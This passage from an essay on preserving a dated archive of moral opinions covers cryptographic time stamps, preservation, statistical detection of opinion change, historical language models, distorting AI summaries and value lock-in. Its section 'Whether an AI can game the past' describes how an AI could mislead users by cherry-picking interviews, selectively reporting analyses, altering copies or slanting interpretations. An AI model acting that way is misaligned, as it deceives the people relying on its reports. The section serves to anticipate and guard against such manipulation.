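The guidance also discusses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Those that hide their contents best reveal nothing about a deleted record, however powerful future computers become. But with a powerful enough computer, the archive could pass off a different record as the original. No scheme can be perfect in both respects, so an archive has to choose whether to give the stronger guarantee to participants' privacy or to the integrity of the evidence.

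### Keeping the files for decades

Time stamps can reveal damage to an archive, but repairing it requires copies. If three libraries each have a 10% chance of losing their copy by 2045, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But the losses may be linked. Three copies on one company's servers could disappear because of a single unpaid bill, and three in one country could be subject to the same court order. Copies are safer at institutions with different funders, software and governments.

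The archive's files must also remain readable. In 1986 the BBC published the Domesday Project, a record of British life with about a million contributors, on video discs that needed a special player. By 2002 so few players still worked that specialists had to rescue the data. Plain text, simple tables and uncompressed audio are safer than any format that depends on one company's product. The archive should also store its questionnaires and codebooks with the answers. Converting a file to a newer format changes its hash, so the archive must keep the original file to preserve the proof of date.

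Institutions are harder to preserve than files. National libraries and old universities have good records of survival, but the Belfast Project ran into serious trouble within ten years even though its host, Boston College, was founded in 1863. An archive should therefore name a successor in advance, set aside money for renewals, and write down who may change the access rules.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper hosted by the research organisation Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) are much more optimistic about digital information. They argue that error correction would make mistakes extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years, and that copies in many places would survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. The simplest form of error correction stores each bit three times and goes with the majority. If each copy is independently wrong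 with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.001 that is about three in a million, and regular repairs stop errors from building up.

This part of Finnveden and colleagues' argument is persuasive, but it assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They also claim only that this would be feasible, not that it will happen. In 2026, people still have to pay for the storage and make the repairs. Even if the bits were perfectly preserved, a reader in the distant future would need to know what "morally acceptable" meant to an American in 2026. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that preserved minds, human or artificial, could answer such questions, but nobody can yet build one that is known to be faithful.

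Every additional copy also makes withdrawal harder. An archive could distribute encrypted copies widely, keep each record's key in only a few places, and destroy the key when someone withdraws. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the data remain available indefinitely. Someone who withdrew her views on euthanasia in 2030 might find in 2060 that anyone could read them. For the most sensitive interviews, it would be safer to keep a few copies at institutions that have agreed in writing to delete them on request, though this increases the risk of losing every copy.

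## How later researchers could use the archive, and the risk of freezing old views

Suppose the files survive until 2045 and their time stamps are verified. A researcher comparing moral views in 2026 and 2045 must still assume that the old judgments accurately record what people thought. Anyone who wants an AI system to act on those judgments must also make the much larger assumption that they are worth following.

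### Detecting change

Say that 60% of 1,000 people in the archive approved of a practice in 2026, and 52% of another 1,000 people approve of it in 2045. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one pair of samples to the next, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The fall of 8 points is 3.6 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. If weighting reduced each sample to the equivalent of 640 people, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the fall would still stand out. Opinion has therefore really changed, provided that the samples are comparable and the question measures the same thing in both years.

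The two percentages can't show whether people were misled, learned something or faced new circumstances, or even whether anybody changed their mind. By 2045, roughly 30% of adults will be people who were children or not yet born in 2026. If everyone else still approves at the old rate of 60%, approval of about 33% among these new adults would bring the total down to 52%. The researcher can check this if the archive recorded years of birth. She would learn more by interviewing some of the original participants again.

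Recorded reasons narrow the possibilities further. Suppose the practice is eating chickens from crowded sheds, and the people who approve give these main reasons (the figures are invented):

| Main reason for approving | 2026 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| The birds barely feel pain | 25% | 8% |
| People are entitled to use animals for food | 20% | 21% |
| Cheap food matters more | 15% | 23% |
| Total who approve | 60% | 52% |

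If research since then has shown that chickens feel pain much as mammals do, the drop in the first row looks like learning. The rise in the third row is harder to interpret. Food may have become more expensive, which would be a new circumstance, or some people who lost one defence may have adopted another. If the new reasons closely followed the wording of a popular chatbot, she would have reason to suspect its influence, since experiments show that chatbots can shift moral judgments. But the chatbot might have been giving people good arguments, so she should also check the change against the standards that participants set in 2026 for revising their own views.

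### Predicting withheld records

In a more ambitious use, a researcher could hide part of the archive, fit a moral theory or an AI system to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden part. If she hides some people's judgments, she tests whether the theory describes the population. If she hides every question about animals, she tests whether principles inferred from other topics carry over to that one. If she hides the later years, she tests whether the theory can forecast later judgments from earlier ones.

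A success rate means little without a baseline. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares AI models' forecasts of individual people's survey answers with two simple baselines. One uses only how often other respondents gave each answer, and the other is a regression, a statistical formula based on the same background facts about the person. The comparison uses a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

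The Brier score, a common rule of this kind, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If 60% of people approve of a practice, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the individuals and gives each a 60% chance of approving scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on average. A theory that predicts with certainty that everyone approves will be right about 60% of them but score 0.40, which is worse. People also waver, which limits how accurate any theory can be. Even a perfect theory of a woman who gives her usual answer 90% of the time will be wrong about one answer in ten.

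An AI system might also have read the hidden records during its training. The archive's builders should therefore keep a random portion of the records sealed for tests like these. If the published hash root covers the sealed records, nobody can later swap them without detection for records that suit a favoured theory.

Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to forecast results of the 2024 General Social Survey, which were newer than its training data. It predicted that Americans would keep becoming more liberal on the questions tested, but their views had become less liberal.

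Even an excellent score would show only that a theory fits past opinion. A theory that implied same-sex relations were wrong would have predicted most Americans' answers on the subject in the 1973 General Social Survey, but not in the 2018 survey. If prediction were a test of truth, the theory would have been true in 1973 and false 45 years later. It would be better to fit theories only to judgments that people kept after serious reflection, but those judgments can still be wrong.

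The test is more useful for finding conflicts. If a theory predicts people's verdicts on lying, theft and promises but fails on animals, either the theory is missing something or people are making an exception they can't justify. Someone working towards reflective equilibrium has to resolve such conflicts, and the recorded reasons are a good place to start.

### Reading the past through language models

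A researcher with a hundred thousand records may prefer to train a language model on them and question the model. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with 38 gigabytes of text from nine centuries, dated from 1221 to 2022 and including books, laws and newspapers. They further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model separately on each century's text, producing 18 historical models. They then asked the models thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and turned the answers into scores on 19 scales.

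The historical models stand in for the people of their time in three tasks. In each, an AI system meets the centuries in order:

- **PG-Follow:** the system has to match the values of the current century.
- **PG-Predict:** it has to come close to the values of later centuries as well.
- **PG-Coevolve:** it influences a simulated population while learning from it, and its score depends on how close the population comes to the values of later centuries.

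The best scores were 7.0 out of 8, 31.7 out of 45 and 39.0 out of 45. The method that did best on the prediction task made no predictions and only retrained the system on each century's preferences as they arrived. Other methods extended past trends. For example, if an 18th-century model preferred one answer (scored −1) and the 19th-century model preferred the other (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the 20th century, a strong preference for the second answer. Straight-line methods never came first. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. High scores are also less impressive because the models from all nine centuries gave similar answers on some scales.

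The scoring also builds in an assumption about progress. Qiu and colleagues aimed to be neutral about the direction of moral change, but two of the tasks reward closeness to later values, whatever those are. If values had become crueller over a century, a system that predicted the change would have scored higher for it.

The historical models are also weak evidence of what people believed in their centuries. Llama 3 was trained on the modern web before any medieval text, and the researchers used another present-day model to clean up the old documents and translate them into modern English. The 13th-century model's answer about God and the king, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", reads like a modern encyclopedia describing someone else's belief. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values,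 and that it is hard to extrapolate moral concepts that haven't been invented yet.

Several teams have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a model trained on Polish writing from before 1918, points out that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and other modern traces. To teach the model to answer questions, they used answers made almost entirely from words in a period source, although a present-day model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions. In a test with 2,344 historical events, TypewriterLM assigned lower probability to events after its cutoff than to earlier ones, while a modern model showed little difference.

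Keeping later information out of a historical model is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. An early version could give details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Misdated modern documents can cause this, as can later introductions and footnotes in old books. The team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies during training. Levine and colleagues accept that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and one version wrote in listicles afterwards.

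A model's cutoff date also doesn't show which earlier year its answers reflect. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, talkie sometimes answers that James Buchanan is the current president and that Abraham Lincoln will succeed him, which would make the year about 1860. Its answer about divorce could likewise mix opinions from 70 years apart. A dated archive would let researchers train on a single year, but one year of interviews is far too little text to train a capable model from scratch.

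The only direct comparison with polls found weak agreement. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compared a period model's majority answers to contested moral questions with the oldest available survey results. They agreed in direction on five of eight questions, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 36% of the time. The polls were also newer than the model's texts, so the paper treats agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against opinion in its own era. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. TypewriterLM is an example of the sampling problem, since nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library.

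### Summaries that change the values

A model that only summarises the archive can also distort it. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2021, researchers asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts whose values might clash with mainstream American ones.

| Text | Summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 kept the values reasonably well, 1 blamed the Greens party, 1 reversed the values |
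| Passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 kept the values reasonably well, 6 changed them |
| Speech on refugees by Angela Merkel | 20 | 6 were faithful, 10 changed the values, 5 were nonsensical or irrelevant |

The last row adds up to 21, so either one of its counts is wrong or one summary falls into two groups. Under the Australian law, owning a gun is a privilege that depends on public safety. The reversed summary warned of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and told readers to urge their representatives to vote against the bill. Another summary turned Merkel's defence of admitting refugees into a call to limit immigration.

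Johnson and colleagues attribute these changes to American values in the training data. That explanation fits the gun example well, but some of the other changes could simply come from poor summarising. The passage from de Beauvoir describes a male fantasy ironically, without saying that she objects to it, and a human who didn't know the book might misread it too. The summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents kept more of the original values. The team chose its examples to illustrate the problem, not to measure how common it is, and current models summarise far better than GPT-3 did.

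Readers of an archive can't tell from a fluent summary what it has changed. Suppose a model turns "I think it's wrong, but I'd never tell anyone else what to eat" into "opposes eating meat". The woman who said it could object in 2026 but probably not in 2060. Collectors should let participants check any summary while they are available, and store it beside the original words. Later researchers should generate each of their own summaries several times and read a random sample of the records in full.

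### Extrapolating from archived views

Some AI safety researchers want to work out what people would think under better conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

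An archive could supply the starting points for such an extrapolation, along with people's own views on what should change their minds. But an AI simulating years of reflection would also have to choose the order of thousands of arguments, which the archive can't supply. Order swayed even the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, so two reasonable orders might lead the same person to different conclusions, with nothing in her record to show which one to trust.

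Wei Dai's 2018 suggestion focuses more on the conditions of reflection. He imagined detailed computer emulations of human brains living together in a safe, familiar virtual setting, where nobody could manipulate them and they would not face strange situations before they were ready. An AI's ultimate goal would refer to whatever these idealised humans concluded in reflective equilibrium. Running the emulations would take far too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people. If those people's values later became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them once it could work out the idealised humans' conclusions directly.

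One objection is that sheltered people lack relevant experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens doubted that waterboarding was torture until he underwent it in 2008. Dai answers that idealised humans could choose such experiences at their own pace. Another commenter pointed out that the emulations might be inaccurate, and so worse judges than the people they copy. An archive would help a little, because an emulation that couldn't reproduce a person's recorded answers and reasons would be suspect. But even an emulation that passed this test could diverge from the person later, because the test checks only its starting point.

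Tamsin Leake's proposal, which she calls question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses data from the past very differently. It works roughly like this:

1. A computer generates a gigabyte of random data, the "question", and shows it to a user.
2. The user spends a set period, such as a day, at the computer and then saves a file, the "answer".
3. A powerful AI later works out what the answer would have been if the question had instead read "what should the utility function be?" A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are.
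4. The imagined user can reply with a formula, or can pass her notes to another imagined copy of herself, who gets a fresh day to improve on them. This can continue for as many rounds as she needs.
5. The AI pursues whatever formula finally comes out.

The random data is almost certainly unique, so it can identify one person at one moment, but it contains no information about anyone's values. The AI has to study that person, for instance through a brain scan, to find out what she would have said. An archive of moral judgments, by contrast, describes what people value and may be designed to make those people hard to identify.

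Leake's proposal, QACI, remains a thought experiment, and its readers have raised serious problems. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably pursues a goal of this kind. "What she would have answered" may also have several defensible meanings that lead to different formulas. And over millions of rounds, even a rare mistake by one copy could ruin the result. Leake suggested consulting a thousand copies at each step and discarding garbled answers, but admitted she had no solution if a bad idea spread among all of them.

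### Whether an AI can game the past

Using a past moment is attractive because nobody can tamper with it now. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. An AI whose goal is to win human approval can succeed by manipulating the humans. In the discussion of QACI, one defender wrote that an AI "can't Goodhart the past", because the events in the past interval have already happened.

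No AI in 2045 can change what a woman said about chickens in October 2026. But people in 2045 will have only copies of what she said, and somebody will have to choose which records to look at and decide what they mean. An AI could bias the result by altering the copies, or by influencing which records are chosen or how they are interpreted.

The easiest way for an AI to mislead its user is to select which interviews to show. If 60% of 1,000 people approved of a practice, it can still show 20 moving, genuine interviews with people who condemned it. It can also run many analyses and report only the significant results. With 20 questions, five ways of weighting the sample and no real change in opinion, about five of the 100 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. Altered copies are easier to catch because their hashes won't match the published root, but only if someone checks,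 and a reader who asks an AI to check must trust it again. Interpretation leaves the most room for distortion. "Wrong" in 2026 might mean "wrong for me" or "wrong for everyone", and an AI that benefits from one reading can easily find arguments for it.

Researchers can limit selective use of the records by publishing their analysis plan before opening them and by choosing quotations at random. They have no comparable safeguard against misinterpretation, though they have to guess less about what people meant from full interviews than from tick-box answers.

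Outside groups can also still influence judgments that haven't been collected yet. If people learn in 2030 that companies will train AI systems on the archive, activists and businesses will have a reason to fill the 2031 round with participants who favor their views, though it would be too late to affect the records from 2026.

### The slavery objection

An archive from 1800 would have recorded wide acceptance of slavery. The US census that year counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people, about one in six of the population, and Britain's slave trade was still legal. Many defenders of slavery were educated, calm and confident, gave the same answer every time, and had replies to the main objections. Their views would have passed most of the tests for a considered judgment. Rawls's rule against personal gain would exclude the slaveholders, but not the many people in Boston or London who owned nobody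 and saw little wrong with slavery. The archive's builders would probably not have interviewed enslaved people.

Suppose the makers of a powerful AI had trained it at the time to respect those considered judgments. It might have treated abolition as value drift and argued skillfully against it for the next two centuries. This would be value lock-in, where one set of values persists for a very long time because institutions or machines keep reproducing it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make such stability feasible. We have no reason to think that 2026 is the first year without a comparable mistake, and people today would not know which of their views was the mistaken one.

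The usual reply is that an archive provides evidence and has no authority. Someone reading the 1800 records could see that defenders of slavery relied on false claims about Africans' abilities and on predictions of economic ruin that she could check. Historians use such material this way. The reply is good but incomplete, because the builders can't control how people use the archive decades later. A company that needs a target for its AI may be tempted to use a large, well-documented set of human values.

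It is also hard to decide how much weight the old judgments should carry. With no weight, they can't act as a check on conclusions that people reach with the help of AI, but with any weight, they would have counted against abolition in 1800. The best compromise is probably to require people who disagree with the archive to explain why. Abolitionists could have done this easily, but people whose values an AI had corrupted might also produce an explanation they found satisfying.

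A second reply is that the archive would include dissenters. In January 1800, Absalom Jones and about 70 other free Black people in Philadelphia petitioned Congress over slavery and the kidnapping of free people, and the House voted 85 to 1 against encouraging the petition's wider requests. An archive that held both the petition and the majority's reasons would have given later readers the case for abolition in the words of people who knew slavery's effects. But it would also have preserved the views of dissenters who wanted slavery to be harsher, so readers would need a reason from outside the archive to side with Jones. And some victims of a moral mistake, such as the chickens, can't dissent at all.

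If an archive records what people think should change their minds, later readers can criticise them by their own standards. Someone in 1800 might have said that he would oppose slavery if he saw proof that enslaved people were his intellectual equals. Later readers could then argue, without relying on their own morality, that such proof should have changed his mind. They could not say the same of a neighbour who said that only Scripture could change his mind and that he had already read it. A society that is wrong about slavery may also be wrong about what counts as a reason to change one's mind.

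The last reply is to keep collecting judgments. If there had been rounds in 1800, 1820 and 1840, no single year would be taken to represent humanity's views, and readers could see how opinion was changing. This is the strongest protection against treating one moment as final. But a trend doesn't justify a moral view any more than a snapshot does, and trends can reverse, as GPT-4o's failed forecast showed. Every round after 2026 will also come from people who have spent longer talking to AI systems. If their values are being corrupted, repeated collection will record the corruption and may make it look like progress.

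Moral views could freeze even without an archive. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI systems trained on present-day text and preferences can already entrench today's blind spots. If those systems go on to write much of what people read, a society could settle into its current views without anyone noticing the alternatives. A record of old dissent and arguments at least makes those alternatives visible.

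Participants can also say whether they want the future to follow their judgments. The invented woman in the complete record above did not want to bind even her later self. If most people answer as she did, anyone who trains an AI to enforce the archive's judgments will be going against the participants' own judgment that the future should not be bound by them. But many people in 1800 would have wanted their descendants to keep slavery. An archive that invites people to release the future from their views must also record the answers of those who refuse.
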